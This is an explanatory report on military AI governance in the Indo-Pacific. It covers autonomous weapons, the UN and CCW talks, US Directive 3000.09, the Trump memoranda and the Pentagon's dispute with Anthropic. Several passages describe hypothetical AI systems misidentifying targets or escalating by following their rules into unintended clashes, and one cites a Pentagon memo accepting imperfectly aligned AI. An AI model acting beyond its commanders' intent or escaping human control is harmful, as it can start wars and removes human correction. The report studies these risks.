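# Military AI norms in the Indo-Pacific: what governments want, what they have agreed and what divides them

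## What military AI is, and how it could start or worsen a conflict

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces for any purpose. Much of it does routine work, such as forecasting when an engine will need repair, planning the movement of supplies, sorting satellite photographs and running war games. Some helps commanders choose targets, and some steers weapons. Governments in the Indo-Pacific are adopting these systems while still arguing over the rules. The region stretches from Pakistan and India through Southeast Asia to China, Japan, the Koreas and Australia, and the United States also keeps large forces there.

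Militaries have used AI for decades. In the late 1980s the United States developed a program that worked out how best to transport troops and supplies. According to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), AI became a strategic priority only in 2017, when the US Defense Department founded Project Maven, which uses software to recognise targets in surveillance data, and China published a national AI plan that covered security as well as the economy. The paper cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The general-purpose models behind today's chatbots have since made military AI available to smaller states, which can license models they could never afford to train.

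AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the computer or the combustion engine than the missile, so nobody can count or ban it as a single thing. Three uses matter most for the risk of war, and each carries a different danger.

### Weapons, advice and nuclear command

An autonomous weapon is one that, after a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some loitering munitions fit this definition because they circle over an area until their sensors match something to a target description, then dive on it. Drones flown by remote pilots and robot boats that navigate by themselves but wait for an order to fire are not autonomous weapons. Mishra and colleagues expect underwater craft that patrol narrow sea passages and swarms of drones that wear down air defences. Crewless boats appeal to navies because they can enter contested water without putting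 sailors at risk. The danger is that the rules of attack are fixed beforehand, and the weapon may apply them in circumstances the commander did not foresee.

Specialists describe a person's role in relation to a "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine needs that person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts unless someone stops it, and with the human outside the loop, it acts without anyone intervening. Governments disagree about which of these counts as human control.

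A decision-support system analyses information and recommends actions to a commander, who decides. Ukraine's forces used one from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence, which helped them locate Russian troops during the liberation of Kherson. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems use satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to support targeting. These systems don't fire weapons, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them. But a commander who has only a minute to check each target on a long list can exercise little judgement, and the list may already contain errors from the analysis.

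Nuclear command and control is the network of sensors, communication links, plans and people through which a leader learns of an attack and decides whether to order a nuclear strike. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. But AI can also enter before that decision, in the software that interprets radar and satellite signals, where a false alarm would misinform the leader who has to make it. Early warning is also poorly suited to machine learning, because these systems generally learn from very large sets of examples, and such data may not exist for an event as rare as a nuclear attack, according to *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS.

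### Where rival forces meet

According to CNAS, much of the danger arises in crises short of war, when rival forces operate close together and national leaders do not fully control their own units. The Indo-Pacific has at least five places where these conditions exist.

Chinese aircraft and warships operate around Taiwan, which Beijing claims and the United States arms. China's claims in the South China Sea overlap with those of the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brunei and Taiwan, and the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States. The Korean peninsula has had an armistice but no peace treaty since 1953. China and India have never agreed where their Himalayan border runs, and a brawl there in June 2020 killed at least 24 soldiers. India and Pakistan, which both claim Kashmir, fought with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025. Each of these disputes involves at least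 one government with nuclear weapons.

Officials share this worry. In 2025, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran five regional consultations on military AI, including one for the Asia-Pacific in Seoul. Participants consistently raised the danger of escalation, including between nuclear-armed states (Afina, 2026, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*).

### Four routes to a war that nobody ordered

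The simplest way for military AI to start or worsen a conflict is through a false reading of intelligence. Software labels an image or an intercepted message, and a hurried analyst passes the label on. The word "probably" gets lost as the report moves up the chain of command, and a commander moves ships based on what now looks like a fact. CNAS calls such systems brittle: they may do well in a laboratory and then fail abruptly when conditions change. For example, a model might learn in calm weather to recognise China's maritime militia, the fishing boats that take orders from the state. It might then mislabel ordinary trawlers sheltering from a storm beside a Philippine-held reef as a force massing to seize it. If Manila sent its navy in response, Beijing, which had ordered nothing, would see an unprovoked advance. This example is hypothetical, but in the spring of 2026 US forces prepared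 to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false, AI-assisted report, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

Speed can start or worsen a conflict even when the software is perfectly accurate. One side uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. Its rival, afraid of being hit first, does the same. Each saves time by cutting the steps at which a person might have questioned the information, asked a superior or telephoned the other side. The end point is combat too fast for people to follow, in which they lose the ability to limit or end the fighting. American writers call this "hyperwar", and Chinese writers call it a battlefield "singularity".

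Air-defence officers on the Taiwan Strait could have only minutes to respond to an approaching aircraft. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a fighter flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs little more than four minutes to get from the middle to the coast. An officer who takes two minutes to identify it has about two left to consult anyone. AI could help by identifying the aircraft in seconds, giving the officer nearly two more minutes. The armed forces could use that time to check the information or to shoot sooner, and fear of a faster enemy pushes them towards shooting.

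Two automated systems can also start a clash by reacting to each other. Suppose that a Chinese and an American robot boat are patrolling eight kilometres apart near a reef in the South China Sea, and that each follows the rule "if the other approaches, halve the distance". One drifts closer, and each then responds to the other's approach. After three moves they are one kilometre apart, though no commander on either side chose to come so near. If one boat is also programmed to disable anything that comes within a kilometre, it opens fire, even though both boats have worked as their designers intended.

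CNAS made this argument in January 2021, and part of it is now out of date. It pointed out that a sailor can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while no AI system of the time could. Language models can now handle loosely worded instructions of that kind. Testing remains a problem. A navy cannot rehearse every encounter, and it cannot try out its software against a rival's because both sides keep theirs secret, so the two systems may not be fully tested together until a crisis.

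Military AI can worsen a conflict by making it harder for a government to tell whether an incident was deliberate. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a missile that flew into Pakistan and came down without killing anyone. India publicly blamed a technical malfunction two days later. Pakistan did not fire back, but its officers had to judge within minutes, without that explanation, whether an attack had begun. No AI was involved, but an autonomous aircraft that strayed across the same border would be harder to interpret. As well as an order or a malfunction, the cause could be software that ran correctly but did something nobody wanted. The government responsible might have computer records showing that it did not order an attack, but be unwilling to share them because they would reveal how its weapon works. A government that did order an attack could also falsely blame a malfunction.

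AI could also make war less likely. Better surveillance may give governments a more accurate picture of each other's strength, which CNAS says could help prevent miscalculation. Mishra and colleagues expect more accurate targeting to reduce mistaken attacks and harm to civilians. Losing a drone kills no one, so a government may find it easier not to retaliate, but leaders may also be tempted to send drones where they would never send a crew. It is unclear which effects will prevail, and the answer probably differs from one use to another. Rules can be justified even if AI is not dangerous on balance, as long as they can prevent some of these accidents without too many drawbacks.

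### What a promise obliges a state to do

Governments can respond with several kinds of instrument, and they often describe the weaker kinds in language that sounds like law.

| Instrument | What it obliges a state to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | Obey the terms as international law once it has joined; other members can hold it responsible for a breach | The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members can accept a ban on blinding lasers |
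| Political declaration | Nothing in law; a state that ignores its word risks its reputation | The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul |
| Confidence-building measure | Usually nothing in law; the state offers to notify, explain or answer a call, and keeps its weapons | The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up |
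| National policy | Nothing towards other states; the government directs its own forces and can change the policy alone | The five ethical principles for AI that the US Defense Department adopted in 2020 |

Mishra and colleagues found no global agreement regulating military AI as of November 2025, only overlapping, non-binding frameworks. Lonergan classes the US-China channel as a confidence-building measure because it has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. Some Cold War confidence-building measures between Washington and Moscow were binding, however, such as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for warships and aircraft that met at close quarters.

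Legal force is also a poor guide to practical effect, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, while a national policy can shape what an officer does every day. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a national security memorandum under which commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting their obligations as they adopt AI. A later president could withdraw the memorandum without asking other governments, much as Trump in 2025 revoked the previous administration's order reinforcing the 2020 principles.

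### Who talks, and what they call it

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track I, officials negotiate for their governments, and only they can commit a state. Track II brings together academics, retired officers and other experts from rival countries who have no official standing. They can test ideas that no minister would yet risk proposing, and their governments can disown the ideas if they fail. Track 1.5 mixes the two groups, usually with officials speaking in a personal capacity, so that a proposal reaches people who could act on it before anyone has to defend it in public. The significance of a report that two countries "held talks on military AI" therefore depends on the track.

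On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order instead uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. A program that schedules aircraft repairs could qualify. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the older term, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* by the law firm Wiley (2026). The president has also asked for a proposed new legal definition, so the two terms could eventually have different legal meanings.

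As a result, one set of talks can have two names. In the American account of the September 2026 summit, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and to create a channel for "SI incidents"; in the Chinese account, they can continue their dialogue on AI. Allies have also had to adjust. The Quad, a partnership of the United States, Japan, India and Australia that is not a military alliance, held a leaders' summit in Manila on 17 November. The joint statement, published as the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), uses the American term throughout, with a footnote: "In Australia, India, and Japan, ‘Super Intelligence’ refers to ‘artificial intelligence.’" The leaders promised investment in trusted systems and wider access to them across the region, but did not mention the risks of military AI, which governments discuss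 in other forums.

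## The global texts on military AI, and which Indo-Pacific governments support them

Governments have written several texts on military AI since 2023, but none yet creates a new legal obligation. The United States drafted a political declaration and invited other governments to join it. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits, each ending with a text for governments to endorse. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly votes every autumn on resolutions about autonomous weapons and, since 2024, military AI in general. A smaller group of states meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to draft rules on autonomous weapons that could become a treaty.

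### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. A government that endorses it agrees to review its AI systems for compliance with the laws of war, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and train the people who operate the systems. It should also test each system for the system's clearly defined purpose and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration applies to all military AI, including decision-support software. It has no legal force, and each government judges its own compliance. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore endorsed it, but China, India and Russia did not.

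The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, bring together ministers, military officers, companies and academics. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a Call to Action that encouraged states to write national strategies and keep talking. According to Afina, it put the subject high on many governments' agendas.

The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a more detailed text, the twenty-point Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024). The Blueprint singles out five uses for particular attention: weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It says that "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines" and that the staff who use a system should be able to understand, explain and trace its outputs. It also calls for "appropriate human involvement" but does not define "appropriate".

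Its clause on nuclear weapons is more demanding, calling for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use them. The understanding that the United States and China reached in 2024 concerned the decision itself, while "informing" also covers the advice a leader gets from an analyst or software on whether a flash on a satellite image is a missile launch or a fire. The first version of the American declaration used the same wording, but Washington dropped it from the second.

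The Blueprint commits governments to little. In most of its twenty points, they "affirm", "recognize" or "stress" something. They "commit" in only three, to further discussion, cooperation to help less experienced countries, and continued dialogue. Another point states that responsible use need not hamper research and development. A government could therefore endorse the whole text without changing any weapons programme, though it might find it harder to defend a system that its own operators could not explain.

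The summits on military AI have lost their most important supporters, the United States and China. Both endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague, but only the United States joined the roughly 60 countries that endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul. The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026, produced a text on practical matters such as clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and the United States and China did not. India declined to endorse the Hague and Seoul texts. South Korea has supported the process throughout, co-hosting the first summit and hosting the second.

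### How governments voted at the United Nations

All 193 UN members can vote on disarmament resolutions twice, first in the General Assembly's First Committee, usually in early November, and again in the full Assembly, usually in December. The resolutions recommend action but do not bind states.

In 2023 Austria put forward the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The 2024 resolution arranged informal consultations in New York, open to every member. The 2025 resolution went a little further by calling on the members of the Geneva convention to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. New Zealand, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Kiribati and Tonga were among the sponsors of the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous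 weapons systems* (2025).

Two other resolutions deal with AI beyond autonomous weapons. One, first introduced in 2024, covers AI in the military domain and its implications for peace and security. The First Committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The other, proposed by Mexico in 2025, covers the risks of building AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The committee approved it the same day by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

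The table shows how fourteen governments voted on three of these texts. The 2024 column comes from the UN General Assembly's own record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). For 2023, Human Rights Watch (2024) named every government that voted no or abstained, so the others either voted yes or were absent. For the nuclear resolution, Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* named the eight governments that voted no, so "Not opposed" in that column can mean a yes vote, an abstention or an absence.

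| Government | Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2023 | Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2024 | AI in nuclear command, First Committee, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes or absent | Yes | No |
| Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand | Yes or absent | Yes | Not opposed |
| Singapore, Philippines, Indonesia, Vietnam | Yes or absent | Yes | Not opposed |
| Pakistan | Yes or absent | Yes | Not opposed |
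| China | Abstained | Abstained | Not opposed |
| India | No | Abstained | Not opposed |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| North Korea | Abstained | No | No |

Ten of the fourteen governments in the table supported the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. So did all ten countries that then belonged to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, including close partners of China such as Cambodia and Laos. India abstained, while its neighbours Pakistan, Bangladesh, Bhutan, Nepal and Sri Lanka voted in favour. The four governments in the table that did not support the resolution all have nuclear weapons, but so do the United States and Pakistan, which voted for it.

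Between 2023 and 2024, India went from opposing the resolution to abstaining, while North Korea went from abstaining to opposing it. In both years, China abstained and Russia voted no.

The United States changed its position later. In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, it voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons. Eleven months later, under President Trump, it voted against both texts on military AI. The comparison is imperfect because the resolutions were different, but the one on AI in the military domain called for little more than continued discussion, and only four other countries voted against it.

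The nuclear vote also divided the United States from its Indo-Pacific allies. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution, while Japan, South Korea and Australia did not. The United States had already agreed with China that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so its vote isn't evidence that it supports letting a machine make that decision. The resolution also covered the sensors and networks that feed information into the decision.

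Attendance explains much of the movement in the yearly vote totals, which can be mistaken for changes in opinion. In 2023 the UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) won 164 votes in the First Committee but only 152 in the full Assembly weeks later, when ten fewer countries took part. In 2025 support for that year's resolution on the subject rose from 156 votes in the committee to 164 in the Assembly, where eight more countries took part.

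Few countries oppose the UN General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Three voted against it in the Assembly in 2024 and six in 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), while abstentions fell from fifteen to seven. In the First Committee in autumn 2026, the resolution won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, almost the same as three years earlier.

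A yes vote also commits a government to little. The 2024 resolution led to two days of talks, and a government could vote for it while opposing any treaty, as the United States did. The Assembly's large majorities show that most of the region wants the discussion to continue at the UN, but not how many governments would accept limits on weapons they intend to buy.

### What the regional consultations found

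Some of the reasoning behind these positions emerged in UNIDIR's five regional consultations in 2025, which helped prepare the A Coruña summit. South Korea hosted the Asia-Pacific meeting in Seoul on 20–21 May. Pakistan co-hosted the West Asia and Middle East meeting in Islamabad a month later, so no single meeting covered all of Asia.

Officials described how their armed forces were adopting AI, what worried them and what national policies they had. They also explained why their governments had or had not endorsed the earlier REAIM texts. People from industry, universities and civil society joined part of the discussion.

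Each meeting included an exercise based on a fictional scenario. Participants first acted as buyers of electronic warfare systems, swarms of uncrewed surveillance craft and decision-support software, and decided which assurances mattered most for each. They then considered how to respond to an incident involving an AI system. The exercise showed that much depends on choices diplomats rarely discuss, such as the design of a screen or the records a supplier keeps. For example, if an officer sees only a red box around a ship, a principle of human accountability won't help the officer work out why the software drew it.

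Afina, who attended all five consultations and wrote the summary, found that governments in every region had moved closer together on four matters. They wanted military AI to comply with international law, wanted to reduce its risks, recognised that companies had to be involved, and wanted practical guidance instead of more general principles. Participants also had overlapping fears about escalation, armed groups obtaining AI-enabled weapons, dangerous combinations of AI and cyber operations, and insecure supply chains.

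The governments differed over how to reach that goal. Afina attributes this to their security environments, legal traditions, threat perceptions and levels of technology. Differences in technical capacity affected both what governments feared and which rules they thought feasible. In Southeast Asia, for example, a country that buys its military AI from a foreign company needs that company to open its product to inspection, while a country that builds its own may care more about keeping it secret.

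Many governments also preferred to negotiate inside the UN, which may help to explain why so many Asian states that vote for the General Assembly's resolutions have been slower to sign texts from outside it. Participants wanted REAIM to continue, but to support the UN's work rather than compete with it.

These findings call for some caution, partly because South Korea and Spain, two of the summit hosts, paid for the study. It also summarises a discussion, and officials can agree in a seminar to things that their governments would resist in a negotiation. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar distinction by UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, at a lecture in Beijing. Geiss said that countries broadly agreed on three principles: the laws of war apply to AI weapons, humans must control the use of force, and AI should stay out of nuclear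 command and control. But he considered a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current climate.

In 2025, 52 countries voted against or abstained on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems, which suggests that even the agreement on principles is weaker than it appears.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

The CCW is the only one of these forums where governments are drafting an instrument that could become binding. It has 128 parties, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Indonesia, Vietnam and North Korea have not joined the convention, so a new protocol would not bind them.

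In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty, a declaration or something else. The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it from session to session.

By December 2025, the draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally defined an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This would exclude decision-support software. It would also exclude a missile that steers itself towards a ship chosen by an officer, because a person selected the target. The experts worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any party could reopen the definition if it disliked another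 part of the text.

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of their chair's remarks to the convention's members. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

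That agreement arguably has the broadest backing of any text among the region's rivals, since the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan could each have blocked it and none did. Its legal status was still undecided at the time.

At the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, New Zealand and six countries from Europe and Latin America wanted the parties to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Most of the states present favoured some kind of binding agreement, but after an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the conference did not adopt a mandate to negotiate one.

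It instead told the experts to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The experts will draft the instrument until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

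News reports differ over who was responsible. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) pointed to Russia, as did a Guardian account relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed the United States as well. These accounts are compatible, because both governments were reluctant to accept binding rules, but it was Russia's objections that the final session failed to overcome.

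Campaigners called the outcome watered down, and they were right on the legal question. But the mandate now requires the experts to write an instrument, whereas before they were collecting elements that might go into one. Thoni expects the instrument to separate weapons that the laws of war already forbid from those that states may use under regulation. Such a text could influence what armed forces buy even if it never becomes law, provided the parties can agree on which weapons belong in each group.

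The consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so the governments that refused to negotiate a treaty this year can refuse again then. Supporters could negotiate their own treaty outside Geneva, as other governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The landmine treaty has more than 160 members, but the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and both Koreas have never joined.

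## The United States: voluntary rules and freedom to field AI quickly

The United States has resisted new international rules on military AI more openly since 2025, but much of its reasoning is older. Under both Biden and Trump, Washington has held that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, and that each government should enforce them through its own policies, testing and chain of command. The two administrations differ over how hard to press other countries to do the same and how much delay to accept for the sake of caution.

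### Why Washington prefers its own rules

The laws of war apply to attacks with any weapon. Commanders may not aim at civilians, may not accept civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and must take precautions before they strike. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon over a harbour crowded with fishing boats has the same duties as one who fires a gun. On this view, existing law leaves no gap for a treaty to fill.

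The remaining task is to ensure that a weapon does what its commander expects. Unlike a treaty, the armed force that buys a missile can test its software and refuse to field a weapon that fails. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, adds that AI can make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians.

The memorandum also accuses unnamed competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". If that is true, a treaty looks like a bad deal for the United States. A few lines of code can determine whether a drone waits for an order to fire, and an inspector could not see the difference by looking at the drone, so a government could sign the treaty and secretly break it. The United States would probably comply and lose an advantage, because Congress, the courts and the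 press can expose a breach. Voluntary declarations are no easier to check, but they don't require a government to give up anything it might need in a war.

Competition with China makes fielding AI quickly more urgent for the United States. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, has argued that his forces cannot keep pace with China's growing military power without AI, according to The Strategist's *Trump's AI strategy puts the Indo-Pacific at a crossroads* (2025). Lonergan quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on autonomous weapons notes that some senior officers have said the United States may have to build such weapons if its competitors do. Falling behind could also lead to war if Beijing came to believe that it could take Taiwan before American forces could respond. Chinese planners can make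 the same argument for keeping up with the United States.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets conditions for building and using these weapons but does not ban them. The Pentagon issued the first version in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. One official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme.

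Its best-known condition is that a weapon's design must leave its users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require human control. For example, a captain might send a loitering munition to destroy any radar of a certain type along ten kilometres of coast within the next half-hour. The captain has used judgement about the target, place and time, even though nobody will approve the individual strike. A strict rule of human control might also require someone to watch the weapon and be able to call off the attack.

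The Pentagon left this phrase unchanged in the revision, and American diplomats have made it central to their position at the UN (CNAS, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity. The vagueness has a purpose, because a crew defending a ship against a dozen missiles cannot weigh each shot as a pilot over a town can. But it also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a particular weapon allows too little judgement.

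Other parts of the directive are more specific. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing, which actions are theirs and how to switch its functions off. Many supporters of human control also want limits of this kind, so the two phrases may differ less in practice than they do in diplomacy.

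An autonomous weapon also needs senior approval twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the weapon enters service, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment must agree. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures can require a new review. For example, a drone approved only for hunting tanks in a desert would need a new review before it hunted boats in the South China Sea.

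Many weapons do not need this review. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| System | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| A loitering munition that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Testing, and senior approval before development and before fielding |
| A missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by an officer | Testing and ordinary approval |
| A warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew supervises | Testing and ordinary approval |
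| A gun that protects a crewless boat from drones while a remote operator supervises | Testing and ordinary approval |
| A jammer that disrupts enemy radar automatically, without physical force | Testing and ordinary approval |
| A cyber weapon, or separate software that recommends targets to a commander | Nothing; the directive does not cover it |

The exemptions for supervised defence apply only to weapons that fire at objects, so a gun that automatically shot at people approaching a base would need senior approval.

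The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person selects, is harder to police. It covers weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that the armed forces field as semi-autonomous can already operate with full autonomy. Only doctrine and policy keep a person in the process. Commanders under pressure could therefore change how such a weapon works without buying anything new.

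The omission of targeting software matters at least as much. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive also binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out.

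The rules are public, but DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review. A rival government therefore cannot easily tell whether officials apply the rules strictly or treat the review as a formality.

The 2023 directive may soon change. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update it and ordered a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 directive is still the latest public statement of the rules.

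### From collecting signatures to moving first

The Biden administration tried to turn American practice into a shared standard. It published guidelines for responsible military AI in 2021, and after revising the directive it recruited more than 50 countries to its political declaration. A 2023 Defense Department release used the phrase "transparent global leader". In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum whose title mentioned both American leadership in AI and "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*).

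On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon under Trump issued three memoranda setting out an "AI-first" programme to be carried out at wartime pace, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for defence contractors. In the strategy memorandum, officials judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk than fielding imperfectly aligned AI, meaning systems that do not fully behave as their users intend.

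The June memorandum cancelled Biden's and extended this approach to the intelligence agencies. It requires them and the armed forces to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to obtain the most advanced commercial models without delay. EPIC, an American privacy group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports civil liberties only in words.

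Yet the memorandum keeps much of the earlier approach to safety. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and officials must write standard testing methods and plan a national test range. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". An operator could meet that definition by stopping a drone after its first mistaken attack, whereas many advocates of human control want a person to be able to prevent the attack.

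The Pentagon is also reorganising itself around autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and an internal memo schedules it to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The dispute with Anthropic

The January orders led to a public quarrel over who may limit what the armed forces do with AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, already worked with the Pentagon but refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It considered today's models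 too unreliable to control such weapons.

The talks broke down at the end of February 2026. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged that decision in court in March.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that a commander needs to know a supplier won't withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's difficulty was that "any lawful use" is broad, because no American law bans fully autonomous weapons. The rules that restrict them are mostly in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite after a supplier has accepted the clause.

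The June memorandum applied the Pentagon's view to every supplier. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. When the memorandum was issued, the Pentagon already had agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

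These terms protect soldiers from losing a system they need. They also weaken one of the few checks on military AI from outside the government, which makes the Pentagon's own safeguards more important.

### How well the Pentagon follows its own rules

The Pentagon has had too few staff to carry out those safeguards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities, including writing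 guidance on generative AI, had got in the way.

The auditors also surveyed weapons projects, including work on target recognition and seeing through camouflage. Officials said such work did not always adhere closely to the department's own rules, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. This does not prove that an unsafe weapon has entered service, and approvals under Directive 3000.09 are a separate process. But because the United States offers national policy as its alternative to a treaty, other countries may ask whether it staffs and follows that policy.

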